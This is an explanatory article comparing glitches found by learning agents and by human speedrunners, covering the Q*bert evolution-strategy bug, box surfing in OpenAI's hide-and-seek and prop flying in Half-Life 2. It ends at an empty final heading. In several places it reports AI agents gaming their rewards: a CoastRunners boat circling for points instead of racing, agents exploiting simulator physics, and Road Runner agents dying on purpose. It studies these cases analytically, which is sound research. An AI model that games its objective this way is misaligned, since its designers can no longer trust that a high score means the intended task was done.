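# Game glitches found by learning agents and by human speedrunners

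## What is a game glitch, and who looks for them?

A glitch in a video game is behaviour that the game's makers did not intend, caused by a fault or oversight in its code or simulated physics. One of the first to become famous is in *Super Mario Bros.*, which Nintendo released in 1985. In World 1-2, a player can get Mario through a brick wall and on to "World -1", an underwater level that repeats until the player turns the game off, according to Axios' *The Super Mario "glitch" that started it all* (2025). Players named the level the Minus World.

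Speedrunners compete to finish games as fast as possible, so they look for glitches that can save time. Learning agents are programs that improve their play based on the score or reward they receive. They come across glitches without looking for them, because a glitch can raise their score.

Most glitches have ordinary causes. Forward, Limmer and colleagues (2024), in *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms*, sorted 237 known glitches in four early Mario games by the programming fault that seemed to cause each. Their worked example is the wall jump in *Super Mario Bros.* On every frame (one update of the screen, about a sixtieth of a second), the program moves Mario according to his speed without checking for walls, then pushes him back out if he has ended up inside one. When the player presses the jump button, the program also tests whether there is a block under Mario's feet. If Mario has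 just run into a wall, he is slightly inside it with one of its bricks under his foot, so the test succeeds and he jumps off the wall. Either routine would be harmless alone, and the glitch comes from the order in which they run.

Faults of timing and leftover state like this one make up 45 percent of the collection. Their share rises from 28 percent in *Super Mario Bros.*, a program of just over 8,000 lines, to 54 percent in *Super Mario 64* (1996), whose reconstructed source code has more than 600,000 lines. Forward and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of things that can interact in the bigger game.

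An exploit is the deliberate or learned use of a glitch, or of a design oversight, to gain score, time or position. In *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly*, Ricksand uses the word more narrowly, for a mechanic that works as designed but has a result its designers didn't intend. In *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, for instance, speedrunners kill their own character because the game revives him closer to where they want to go.

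### Three things that look like glitches

Developers put some odd tricks in games on purpose. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a player can collect extra lives by bouncing repeatedly on a turtle shell near the end of a level. The Escapist's *Miyamoto Reveals Super Mario Bros. Development Secrets* reports an interview in which Shigeru Miyamoto, the game's designer, said that the team had coded the game to allow this and had tested how hard it should be, whereas the Minus World was an accident. Such testimony is rare, and Forward and colleagues, who worked without the original source code, concede that they cannot know whether a given behaviour was intended. They put 14 of their 237 cases under "correct but surprising behavior", for behaviour that players list as a glitch even though the program is probably working correctly. Distinguishing a glitch from an obscure feature therefore often requires guessing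 what the developers intended.

A badly chosen reward is different from a glitch, because the game itself may have no fault. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, which gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The game worked as built, but the researchers had wrongly assumed that a high score would mean winning.

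*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) groups together all behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective but misses its purpose. The category includes agents that do this without any bug and agents that exploit bugs in a simulator, such as a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. A comparison with speedrunners needs to separate the two, because only the second kind depends on a fault in the simulator.

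Some faults exist only in a particular copy of a game, such as one run on an emulator, a program that imitates one machine on another, or a port, a version adapted for a different machine. Nintendo sold *Super Mario 64* for its later Wii console packaged with an emulator, and in that version certain platforms in a lava level slowly rise if the player leaves the game running. Kotaku Australia explained that the game stores a platform's height as a number with a fractional part, which the machine has to round after each calculation. The platforms start below height zero and the Wii version always rounds towards zero, so each rounding error raises them slightly. After about three days, a platform is high enough to let a player skip a jump. Ukikipedia's *Wii VC Round-to-Zero* records that the original Nintendo 64 does not have this rounding error. Players accept the Wii version as a legitimate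 release and use the trick in runs.

### Speedrunners and glitch hunters

A speedrun is an attempt to finish a game, or a set part of it, as fast as possible under rules agreed on by a community. In Scully-Blaker's definition, which later writers quote, the clock usually runs from the first button press the game needs to the last. The rules depend on the category. An "any%" run has to reach the ending by any means, while a "100%" run has to complete nearly everything the game offers. A "glitchless" run can't use glitches, so the community has to decide what counts as one. Ricksand notes that the *Ocarina of Time* community settled this by vote, listing allowed and banned techniques and acknowledging that the rules are imperfect.

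Glitches matter most in speedruns whose rules allow any glitch. The record for finishing *Super Mario World* without completing a single level was 41 seconds when Forward and colleagues compiled their table.

The speedrunning community is large, but its attention is very uneven. *We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, November 2025) reported that speedrun.com, the most popular site for organising and sharing runs, held over 5.4 million runs and had 2.4 million registered users. The any% category of the platform game *Celeste* had 6,233 verified runs and its small predecessor *Celeste Classic* had over 750, while two of the three little-known games on which the researchers tried their software had only tiny communities.

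The community also includes people who don't race. Glitch hunters look for glitches, often for speedrunners to use. Their finds range from a few extra pixels of height to arbitrary code execution, in which the player places instructions in the game's memory through ordinary play and makes the game run them. Cook and colleagues point out that finding a glitch and finding a use for it are separate steps, and years can pass between them.

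Others build tool-assisted speedruns (TAS). They assemble a run input by input in an emulator, which then plays it back exactly, so human reflexes don't limit what the run can include. Frame advance lets them play one frame at a time. A save state is a stored copy of the game's full memory, and loading it returns the game to that moment, so they can try a jump repeatedly from the same instant. The work can take weeks, months or years, according to speedrun.com's *The Gold Split #18*. Some tricks that players first thought were possible only in a TAS have later appeared in live runs, either because runners got better or because somebody found an easier way to set them up.

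The same formal description covers a TAS author working by hand and a learning agent. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) treats a game as a set of states S and a finite set of actions A, which are the possible controller inputs. Play begins in a fixed state s₀, and each action advances the game by one frame. If the game is deterministic, meaning that the same input in the same state always has the same result, then a list of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ determines the whole run. Finding a glitch means finding a list that leads to a state the game's makers did not expect.

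The controller of Nintendo's 1980s console has eight buttons, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations per frame. At 60 frames per second, a single second of play has 256⁶⁰ possible input sequences, or more than 10¹⁴⁴. Since nobody can try them all, glitch hunters use what they know about games to decide which to try, while learning agents use the score.

### Learning agents

At each step, a learning agent receives an observation, such as the pixels on the screen, and responds with an action, such as pushing the joystick left. The game then returns a reward, usually the points just gained. An episode is one attempt from the start to the end of the game. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes, and today it is usually a neural network with many adjustable weights. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) describes a well-known early example, DeepMind's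 deep Q-network (DQN). DQN received only the pixels, the score and the list of available actions. With the same settings for every game, it beat earlier machine-learning methods in 43 of 49 Atari games.

DQN used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when more reward follows them. The agent learns to increase its total reward over time, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, often with later rewards counting for less, so an action that loses points now can still be worth taking. Early in training, the agent presses keys more or less at random, and the sequences that happen to score shape what it does next.

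Evolution strategies train a policy without evaluating its individual actions. The training program makes many copies of the policy, each with small random changes to its weights, has every copy play whole episodes, and moves the weights towards those of the copies that scored best. The agent that exploited a glitch in the arcade game *Q\*bert* in 2018 was trained this way.

Neither method distinguishes a glitch from skilful play. If passing through a wall raises the score, training reinforces it just as it would a well-timed jump, but it doesn't reinforce a glitch that earns nothing. Human glitch hunters keep far more of what they find. For example, in *Your glitch discoveries*, a forum thread on the TAS site TASVideos, players list many glitches that they say are of no use for speedrunning.

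### Three questions to put to each case

Reports of surprising agents tend to blur whether a glitch was new to everyone or only to the finder. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, DQN learned to dig a tunnel at one end so that the ball would bounce around behind the wall and clear it from the back. PBS reported that the research team had not thought of this. But the tunnel breaks no rule of the game, and *Breakout* had been in arcades since 1976, so the team's surprise is no evidence about what players knew. Human finders can also be unsure whether their discoveries are new. One contributor to the forum thread, listing discoveries in *Gex 3*, acknowledged that the game's speedrunners might well have made them independently. Much of what hunters know passes by word of mouth and in private chats, as Forward and colleagues observe, so a glitch missing from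 every public list may already be known to a few people.

It matters whether people had played the exact version enough to have found the glitch, because we can infer more about the finder if thousands of players missed it over decades than if nobody had a chance to see it. Run counts help a little, but they leave out practice, failed attempts and everyone who played for fun. The version matters because versions of a game can differ in which glitches they contain. When Nintendo remade *Super Mario Bros.* for its next console, the developers kept the glitches they thought harmless, fixed others and capped the endless extra lives at about 128, as they recalled in Nintendo's *Too Difficult Even for a Developer*. Researchers also change games. The *Pac-Man* competitions of the 2010s used a researcher's own reimplementation, which according to Cook and colleagues could not reach the original's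 "kill screen". If a laboratory built a simulated world for a single experiment, almost nobody may have played it.

Players who find a glitch cannot always repeat it. A contributor to the thread once fell to the bottom of the screen in *Sonic Advance* and stayed there, and has not managed to make it happen again in more than ten years. In *The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker*, players long suspected that they could get past a certain barrier. Somebody eventually did it by accident, but it was years before anyone could reproduce it. Using a glitch elsewhere is harder, because the finder needs some idea of what caused it. Another contributor described working on *Harry Potter* games by trying glitches that others had found in new locations. By contrast, a trained agent's policy can repeat a trick that earns reward in episode after episode, but Demis Hassabis of DeepMind told PBS that DQN could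 not carry what it learned from one situation over to the next, which even toddlers can do.

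## How did an evolving agent break Q*bert, and had any human seen the bug before?

In *Q\*bert*, the player hops an orange character around a pyramid of cubes. Landing on a cube changes its colour, and the round ends when every cube has the target colour. The agent played Parker Brothers' 1983 version for the Atari 2600 console. According to Arcade History's *Q\*bert [Model PB5360]*, its pyramid has 21 cubes in six rows, one row fewer than the arcade original. Each cube is worth 25 points and completing a round earns a bonus of 3,100, so a first round with no other points is worth 21 × 25 + 3,100 = 3,625 points.

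The player starts with four lives. The main enemy is a snake called Coily, who hatches from a purple ball and chases Q\*bert around the pyramid. The player loses a life by touching Coily or hopping off the edge. The safe way to get rid of Coily is to wait until he is close and then jump onto one of the flying discs beside the pyramid. Coily jumps after Q\*bert and falls, which earns 500 points.

### The search

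In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) tested whether a very simple evolution strategy from the 1970s, which they called canonical ES, could match a more elaborate one that OpenAI had used on Atari games the year before. They were not looking for glitches. The agent's policy was a neural network with about 1.7 million weights. It received the last four screens it had sampled, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and chose the joystick action it rated highest. It chose an action every fourth frame and repeated it in between (frame skip), so it made about 15 decisions per second.

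In each update, the program makes 798 randomly altered copies of the current network, and each copy plays one game. The program then takes a weighted average of the random changes in the 50 copies that scored best and adds it to the current network.

If θₜ is the list of weights after t updates, the formula is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

where ε₁ is the random noise in the highest-scoring copy, ε₂ the noise in the next, and so on, while σ sets how large the changes are. The factor wⱼ is proportional to ln(50.5) − ln(j), scaled so that all 50 factors add up to 1. The best copy therefore counts for about 8.2 percent of the average and the fiftieth for about 0.02 percent.

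The formula uses only the order of the scores, so a copy that beats the rest by a million points changes the network no more than one that beats them by 25.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues tried this on eight Atari games, with three training runs per game. Each run used 400 processors for 10 hours. One processor kept testing the current network, and the other 399 each played two copies per update, for a total of 798. A thousand updates would take almost 800,000 games, and the longest runs made thousands of updates.

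A game could last at most 25,000 steps, or about 28 minutes of play at four frames per step. The researchers let each game continue until the agent lost all its lives, so it could learn strategies that sacrifice one. They also varied the starting conditions by having the agent do nothing for up to 30 actions at the start of each game.

### Two exploits

Chrabaszcz and colleagues described two odd solutions to *Q\*bert*. In one, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to finish the round. Instead, it repeatedly waits near the edge until an enemy, Coily, is right next to it, then jumps off, and Coily follows. According to the researchers, the agent loses a life each time, but killing Coily earns enough points for an extra one.

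The cartridge's scoring rules do not fit that explanation. Ze_ro (2006), who ran a high-score contest on the AtariAge forum, listed a bonus life after the first five rounds and another after every four more, with no mention of points. An old bug explains the loop better. If Q\*bert jumps off the top of the pyramid to the right with Coily close behind, Coily falls to his death and the game does not deduct a life. The Atari Compendium, a fan-made reference site that credits the bug to a player named Tom E. Swingle, lists the agent's version separately because it goes off the left side. The agent had therefore probably found a mirror image of a bug that players already knew, rather than a way to earn back lives with points.

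In the other solution, which made the news, the agent completes the first round and then hops around, apparently at random. The game does not move on to the second round, but the platforms blink and the score climbs quickly. It reaches almost a million by the time limit, as many points as about 270 ordinary rounds would give. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that they did not know why this happened.

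They tested each finished network on 30 games. The table gives the mean score and standard deviation for all three runs of canonical ES and for three runs of OpenAI's method, which they had rebuilt with OpenAI's help.

| Run on *Q\*bert* | Canonical ES | OpenAI's ES, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 12,775 ± 0 |
| Middle | 16,673 ± 6 | 5,075 ± 0 |
| Worst | 5,137 ± 4,094 | 4,300 ± 0 |

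The spread of scores is larger than the mean because the trick worked so rarely. The agent scored low in 22 of its 30 test games. If those 22 games all ended at a low score L and the other eight at a high score H, the mean is (8H + 22L)/30 and the standard deviation is (H − L) × √(8/30 × 22/30), or about 0.442 × (H − L). Setting these equal to the reported figures gives H ≈ 981,000 and L ≈ 2,100. If the researchers divided by 29 instead of 30 when calculating the standard deviation, the answers are about 969,000 and 6,500. In both cases, eight games scored near a million and 22 scored a few thousand, so no game scored close to the average of 263,242.

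Timing probably determined which games triggered the bug. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) explain in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that the Atari emulator researchers use is deterministic unless they add randomness. The trained network also always chose its top-rated action, so the test games differed only in the idle actions at the start. The agent seems to have learned a sequence of hops that triggers the bug from some starting moments but not others. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend a standard test that would be difficult for such a policy, in which the emulator ignores the agent's choice a quarter of the time and repeats its previous action.

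The researchers later told The Register how they thought training had reached the bug, and Alphr's *AI learns to cheat at Q\*bert* quoted their answer. The agent first had to learn, through many small improvements, to almost complete the first level. They suspected that one of the copies then ran into the bug and scored far more than the others, so it got the largest weight in the next average. That moved the network slightly towards that copy, more copies hit the same bug in the next round, and the process repeated. The formula fits this account, because a single copy that finds the bug contributes only 8.2 percent of one update, but once a few dozen copies find it, they fill most of the top 50 places and their changes make up most of the update.

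It is a reconstruction, though, since they did not report tracing the moment in the training records. The table also shows how much luck was involved. Of six runs on the same game, all using some form of evolution strategy, only one had an average that points to the bug.

### Had any human seen it?

Chrabaszcz and colleagues claimed that their method had found bugs and reached unprecedented scores, but they did not say that nobody had seen the bugs before. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* reported that no human player was believed to have uncovered the tricks, and Alphr wrote that the agent had smashed the all-time record.

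The record claim is wrong. At the time of Ze_ro's contest in May 2006, the record-keeping organisation Twin Galaxies already listed a top score of 2,161,000 for this version. The Atari Compendium's *ATARI VCS/2600 Scoreboard*, updated in October 2025, lists 2,400,000 by Greg Degeneffe, under rules that require an original console and forbid exploiting glitches. The comparison isn't fair in either direction, because the agent had 28 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues note that human records on Atari games took several hours of play and would have been out of reach in half an hour.

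The claim of novelty is also wrong for the baiting trick. During the 2006 contest, 12 years before the agent, a player called supercat asked for a ban on the "top-jumping bug" because anyone could use it to reach any score without clearing the first board. Ze_ro agreed and banned it. Three people in the thread asked what the bug was. One entrant tried it, lost a life and concluded that it did not work, while another found a description through Google and confirmed it in an emulator.

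It is harder to tell whether any human had seen the blinking pyramid before. Many experienced players had never come across it. In a thread that mckafka99 (2018) opened on AtariAge the day after the story broke, a player called Supergun, who had played the game heavily in its day, had never seen it. A commenter under Slashdot's *AI Cheats at Old Atari Games By Finding Unknown Bugs* (2018) had the same experience and suspected the emulator was at fault. The commenter was also surprised that the agent had not used a better-known bug in this version, in which Q\*bert and an enemy pass through each other if they jump towards each other at the right moment.

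But two players said they had seen it. FujiSkunk, replying to Supergun on 2 March 2018, said they had triggered it by accident often enough to know it was a bug. FujiSkunk used to tug on the joystick while the game was still counting up the end-of-round bonus, to get moving as soon as the next round began. Sometimes Q\*bert would hop off the bottom of the pyramid instead, and the next round would start in radically different colours. As far as FujiSkunk remembered, Coily was always on the board when this happened. FujiSkunk could never trigger it consistently and never noticed the extra points. In a separate thread started by LS650 (2018), Mr SQL remembered seeing the mode once on real hardware but didn't know what had caused it.

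Both accounts are memories reported after the news, with no recording or older post to support them, and anyone can recognise a glitch in hindsight. FujiSkunk's account still deserves some weight because it includes details missing from the news stories, such as Coily's presence and the changed colours. It also places the trigger just after the round ends, where players who later reproduced the bug found that timing mattered. Most likely, a few people had run into the bug over the decades, but nobody had recognised it as a source of points or learned to repeat it before the agent did.

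Players may have missed the bug partly because few seem to have competed at the game, though plenty of people owned it. Thirteen people posted scores in Ze_ro's week-long contest. The third-best score on the Twin Galaxies list at the time was 196,475, less than a tenth of the best, and one contestant reached 122,825 within four days. Speedrun.com has a page for the Atari 2600 version, with races to the first extra life. High-score players also had little reason to look for a glitch like this one, because their rules would have banned it and anyone who only wanted endless points could already get them by jumping off the top.

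### What the cartridge does

Reporters and fans asked Warren Davis, who designed and programmed the arcade game, about the bug. Davis told the BBC that he was not familiar with the port's code. He thought the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right", but doubted it would occur in the arcade version. Knight's *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug* reports the same view from Davis's posts on Twitter. Davis's view rules out very little, since he did not write the Atari 2600 version, which Arcade History credits to Dave Hampton.

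The researchers used the Arcade Learning Environment, a research tool that runs old Atari 2600 games in an emulator. The bug could therefore have been in either the game or the emulator, and several people on the forums assumed it was in the emulator. Some of the coverage added to the confusion, with the BBC writing that the researchers had used an updated version of the game and Knight calling it a PC port.

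Settling this took four weeks. On 28 March 2018 a player with the username gsampson35, evidently the Glen Sampson whom the Atari Compendium credits, reported in mckafka99's thread that the bug had been found. The player later pointed to a video of it on a real console, so the fault is in the cartridge's own program. To trigger the bug, a player copies the agent's pattern of hops, pauses for a split second when the round ends, and then moves.

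According to the Atari Compendium, a player who repeats the agent's exact moves on a console or in the emulator Stella can put the pyramid into its glitched state, but a red Coily soon appears and the next round begins normally. Pausing briefly before the first hop prevents this. A member of the forum said the research emulator was an old version of Stella. Small differences in timing may explain why the agent did not need the pause, although nobody has shown this.

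Human players then explored the glitch further than the agent had. Sampson at first found that Q\*bert could move only on the bottom two rows. The Compendium explains that Q\*bert can climb higher by jumping when the square under him is blue. If he reaches the top, a black Coily and garbled graphics appear and the round resets. Jumping onto the remaining disc in the lower left returns the game to normal play.

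No one appears to have published an explanation confirmed from the code. The best attempt is a July 2020 post in LS650's thread by ChildOfCv, a user who had studied how the program uses its memory. The game keeps a list of horizontal positions for objects on the pyramid, with one entry for each row from the second down. Immediately after the list, at address $D0, it stores the timer that counts down the end-of-round bonus. The round ends when the timer reaches zero.

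ChildOfCv suggests that Coily gets into a row that does not exist. The program uses a countdown to move Coily, picking his next square at 7 and moving him there at 0. When a round ends, it freezes him by setting the countdown to a high number. If the program has already picked a square but not yet moved him, the countdown will pass 7 again and the program will pick another, so Coily moves two squares at once. In the agent's game, the round ended with Q\*bert on the bottom row and Coily just above. A double move would take Coily to row 7 of a six-row pyramid. The program would then write his horizontal position where the list would hold a seventh row, but that location is actually the bonus timer. As long as the program kept doing so, the timer could not reach zero and the round could not end.

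This would explain why the bonus never stops, why Coily vanishes from the screen although his sound continues, and why FujiSkunk remembered him being on the board. It does not explain why a pause matters on a console. ChildOfCv called it just a theory and had not yet checked it on a system that shows memory contents. Someone with a save state from the glitched round could easily check whether Coily's position keeps overwriting $D0.

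### Would ordinary reinforcement learning have missed it?

In comments that Alphr quoted, the researchers said they did not know what triggered the bug, but suggested that it might appear only after play that looked bad, such as wasting time or losing a life. In that case, they said, it would be "extremely hard for standard RL to find the bug". An agent that learns from each reward as it arrives will prefer strategies that earn points quickly over those that earn few points for a while and then many.

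Reinforcement learning (RL) programs commonly multiply a reward by 0.99 for every step of delay, so points that arrive 30 seconds later (450 steps at 15 decisions per second) count for only about 1 percent of their value. Canonical ES uses the final score, so delayed points keep their full value. Many RL programs also limit every reward to between −1 and 1, as Toromanoff and colleagues describe, which makes a 3,100-point bonus worth the same as a single cube. Chrabaszcz and colleagues left the scores unchanged.

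However, the conjecture assumes that the bug requires bad play, and the evidence for that is weak. The agent's recorded game looks wasteful. A member of LS650's thread who had watched the video said the agent threw away three lives by jumping off the bottom row, then finished the round on its last one. But losing a life doesn't reduce the score in *Q\*bert*, so training would have done little to remove useless deaths from a sequence that worked. FujiSkunk doubted that the number of lives mattered, and had met the bug in ordinary play by pushing the joystick too early. ChildOfCv's theory requires Coily and Q\*bert to be in the right places at the right moment, but doesn't require the player to sacrifice a life.

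RL agents have also learned to do things that look like bad play. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes RL agents that learn to die on purpose in *Road Runner*, another Atari game, at a precise moment near the end of the first level. Dying sends them back to repeat part of that level, where they earn more points than they could on the harder second one. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their own RL agents tended to settle into any loop that kept giving small rewards. In *Bank Heist*, the agent collected the same bonus again and again until time ran out. The blinking pyramid is also such a loop, so an RL agent that stumbled into it would probably learn to stay there, even with clipped rewards, as long as it kept earning points.

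The harder part for any method is finding the bug the first time, and evolution strategies did not do that reliably either. The other two canonical runs and all three runs of OpenAI's method averaged under 17,000 points. Other methods can also find undocumented Atari bugs. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a tree search, which explores by branching out from states it has already reached, found one in *Montezuma's Revenge* that gives a reward for touching a certain platform while carrying a key. Testing the conjecture properly would require training RL agents on *Q\*bert* for as many games as the evolved networks played, over many runs, and counting how often each method found the bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared two evolution strategies and trained no RL agents of their own.

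## How did box surfing arise in hide-and-seek, and have humans found the same trick?

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Bowen Baker and colleagues trained agents to play hide-and-seek against each other in a simulated 3D world, to see whether competition alone would lead them to use objects as tools. Late in training, the seekers learned box surfing, which means standing on a box and riding it across the floor, to look over the hiders' walls. OpenAI built the game for this experiment, so no human player had a chance to find the trick first, whereas people had owned the *Q\*bert* cartridge for decades before an agent exploited it.

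### The game

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers on a square floor with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The layout changes each episode. At every step, an agent can apply a force to its own body to move or turn, grab the closest object in front of it, and lock an object in place. A grabbed object stays rigidly attached to the agent until it lets go. A locked object can't move, and only the team that locked it can unlock it.

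An episode lasts 240 steps. The seekers can't move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to prepare, and nobody earns anything in this phase. On each of the other 144 steps, every hider gets +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. If the hiders stay out of sight for h of those steps, each hider earns

h − (144 − h) = 2h − 144

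and each seeker earns 144 − 2h. A hundred hidden steps are therefore worth 56 points to a hider and −56 to a seeker.

Agents also lose points for straying too far outside the play area. They get no reward for touching a box or a ramp, so using one helps only if it changes who can see whom.

### Why each strategy led to another

The researchers used self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. The method had already produced strong backgammon and Go programs, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. In the main hide-and-seek experiment, all the agents shared one neural network, but each acted only on its own observations.

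When the hiders find a strategy that works, the seekers' reward falls, and training then favours any change in the seekers' play that defeats that strategy. If the seekers find one, the hiders' reward falls in turn. Baker and colleagues call the resulting series of problems an autocurriculum because the agents set the problems for each other, without needing a designer.

Exploits found through self-play differ from those found in a fixed game because their value depends on what the opponents are doing. The *Q\*bert* bug was worth almost a million points whenever an agent triggered it. In hide-and-seek, a seeker gains little by riding a box while the hiders are running around in the open.

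At first, the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to push boxes together or against walls and lock them, making a fort. Another 75 million episodes later, the seekers learned to push a ramp up to the fort, climb it and jump in. After only about 10 million more episodes, the hiders learned to prevent this by moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before the seekers could move.

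Locking the ramps did not stop seekers from climbing them. After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the fort. The hiders eventually responded by locking all the boxes in advance.

| New strategy | Episodes so far | Steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing and running away | early training | – |
| Hiders build forts | 25 million | 6 billion |
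| Seekers use ramps | 100 million | 24 billion |
| Hiders lock the ramps away | 110 million | 26 billion |
| Seekers surf on boxes | 380 million | 91 billion |
| Hiders lock all the boxes | 458 million | 110 billion |

The last column multiplies the number of episodes by 240, which gives 380 million × 240 = 91.2 billion steps for surfing. A person playing one game a minute without a break would need more than 700 years to play that many episodes. The figure for the final stage comes from Quanta Magazine, which gives a slightly later figure for surfing, almost 390 million episodes.

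About 70 percent of the training before box surfing came after the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away. Much of the delay is probably due to the number of steps in the trick. A seeker has to move a box to the right place, climb the ramp, get onto the box, hold on to it and steer towards the hiders. Most of these actions earn no reward until the seeker can see over a wall, so an agent that completes half of the sequence by chance has little incentive to repeat it.

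The researchers also needed a lot of computing power to get that far. In a test of different training settings, their standard set-up took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours to reach the ramp defence. According to OpenAI's post on the experiment, agents trained with a batch size of 8,000 or 16,000, instead of the standard 64,000, never reached it in the episodes available, so they never faced the problem that surfing solves. Agents also went through fewer stages when the researchers varied the starting conditions less.

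Competition seems to have mattered too. For comparison, the researchers trained agents that were rewarded for reaching situations they had rarely been in before, instead of for success at hide-and-seek. These agents moved objects around with no apparent purpose, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. The researchers judged this by watching the agents, so it is weak evidence about exploits in particular. An agent that seeks novelty might well climb on a box and push, but it would have no reason to keep doing so once it was no longer new.

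### How a seeker can ride a box

Like the wall jump in *Super Mario Bros.*, box surfing combines two rules that cause no trouble separately. An agent moves by applying a force to its own body, and the program allows this even when the agent is off the ground. An agent can also grab a box within reach, and the program doesn't check whether the agent is standing on it. If a seeker on top of a box grabs it and pushes itself forwards, the box moves with the seeker.

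A real person could not travel like this. Someone standing on a box can push themselves forwards with a force F only by pushing the box backwards just as hard. If they are also holding on to the box so that the two move as one, the forces cancel, because F − F = 0. In the simulation, the force on the agent has no opposite force on the box. If the agent has mass m, the box has mass M and friction with the floor is R, the two accelerate together at

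a = (F − R) / (m + M)

as long as F is greater than R.

The missing opposite force is hard to notice while an agent is on the floor, because the agent appears to walk normally. It becomes obvious only when the agent stands on something it can also hold. The boxes are too high to climb without a ramp, so agents could rarely stand on one until they had learned to use ramps.

A seeker riding a box is high enough to look over a fort's walls as it approaches, so it doesn't have to bring a ramp. Locking the boxes works as a defence because an agent standing on a locked box can't move it.

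### What surprised the researchers

Quanta Magazine reports that the first four stages did not surprise the team, which had predicted that the agents would hide, chase and build forts. Baker and colleagues thought the ramp defence would be the last stage. "We were not expecting that to happen," Baker told Quanta about surfing. In its post, OpenAI likewise acknowledges strategies that "we did not know our environment supported".

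Quanta presented box surfing as a more innovative use of tools than the programmers had imagined, while Baker and colleagues listed it among the ways agents exploited small inaccuracies in the environment's design. Both descriptions are reasonable, but surfing, unlike building a fort or using a ramp, would not work with real boxes, because it depends on a force that pushes against nothing. It is therefore poor evidence for the hope, which Quanta reported, that such agents might one day solve practical problems with the objects around them.

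The agents found other exploits too. A summary of OpenAI's post by the technical publisher Packt lists three besides surfing:

- In rare cases, when leaving the play area carried no penalty, hiders took a box and kept running with it.
- Hiders abused the way the simulator handles contact between objects to remove ramps from the play area.
- Seekers found that if they ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, they could launch themselves upwards.

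The endless running came from a badly chosen reward, as did the circling boat in *CoastRunners*, and the designers could stop it by changing that reward. The two ramp tricks came from the simulator, so a designer would have to change the physics or rely on the other team to find a defence.

In an appendix, Baker and colleagues also describe hiders that learned to trap the seekers, which the researchers called "completely surprising". The trap needed no glitch, since people could also shut an opponent in with solid objects.

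### Did humans miss it?

The game had no community of players, so surfing shows only that the agents found something its designers hadn't foreseen. The designers were surprised even though they had written both of the rules that make surfing possible and so had all the information they needed to predict it. But they were studying tool use and weren't trying to break the game. A glitch hunter would try each action in places where the designers probably didn't expect it.

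A fairer test would have experienced glitch hunters control the seekers and try to get into a fort after the hiders had locked the ramps away. Some would probably soon try grabbing a box while standing on it, because *Half-Life 2* players had been doing something very similar for more than 13 years.

### Prop flying in *Half-Life 2*

Valve released *Half-Life 2*, a first-person shooter, on 16 November 2004. The player can pick up and carry many objects, such as paint cans, planks and barrels, which players call props. Speedrunners found that they could use a prop to fly.

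The group behind the speedrun *Half-Life 2 Done Quick* explained the trick in its *Tricks Text*. If the player holds an object underneath themselves, they stand on it. After about a second, the game makes them let go. But if they jump straight away, they keep hold of the object and it follows them up. They land on it, jump again and rise further. With most objects, holding the forward button helps the player stay on top. Flat objects with plenty of standing room are the easiest to use.

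A player called DemonStrate is credited with the discovery. The SourceRuns Wiki's *Flying* records that DemonStrate first described the trick on a forum called HL2World. Years later, in the SourceRuns forum thread *Blast from the past*, DemonStrate recalled sending the speedrun team two recordings and a text file to teach them to fly. As far as DemonStrate knew, the team had not used the trick before. The recordings were still on an old hard drive, and they played once DemonStrate found the right files for an early version of the game.

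This is better evidence than the memories of the blinking *Q\*bert* pyramid, because the original recordings survive, but it doesn't give an exact date. The trick must have been found between the game's release in November 2004 and 8 March 2006, when the team finished its run, according to the SourceRuns Wiki's *Half-Life 2 Done Quick*. Even the later date is 13 years before OpenAI's experiment. It's also unclear whether the discovery began with an accident or an idea, because DemonStrate remembered only "figuring that stuff out".

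In the finished run, the player first flies early in the game, on a can of paint. The whole run took 1 hour, 35 minutes and 15 seconds according to the wiki's table of map times, more than 22 minutes faster than the team's first attempt in December 2004. Many new tricks and routes contributed to that improvement, so it is unclear how much time flying alone saved.

The record-keeping site Speed Demos Archive later removed the run because the team had used scripts, including one that pressed the jump button repeatedly. In December 2014, another speedrunner publicly accused the team of recording many segments with a command that changes the speed of the game. Neither objection is a reason to doubt the flying trick, which later runners also used.

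SourceRuns Wiki describes prop flying as one of the main ways to get around in speedruns on Half-Life 2's old engine, the program that handles the game's physics and graphics. A later SourceRuns team used the old engine to finish the game in 40 minutes. In Kotaku's *Finishing Half-Life 2 In 40 Minutes*, the team named prop flying among the most notable glitches that updates had since removed, though other tricks had saved the team the most time.

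The newer engine tends to release the held object or shift it out of position, but players found they could still fly on a few objects, such as barrels and supply crates, by grabbing them again after every jump. A related trick called wallclimbing, in which the player rolls or bumps an object up a wall while jumping off it, remains very useful in the newer version.

### Prop surfing in other games

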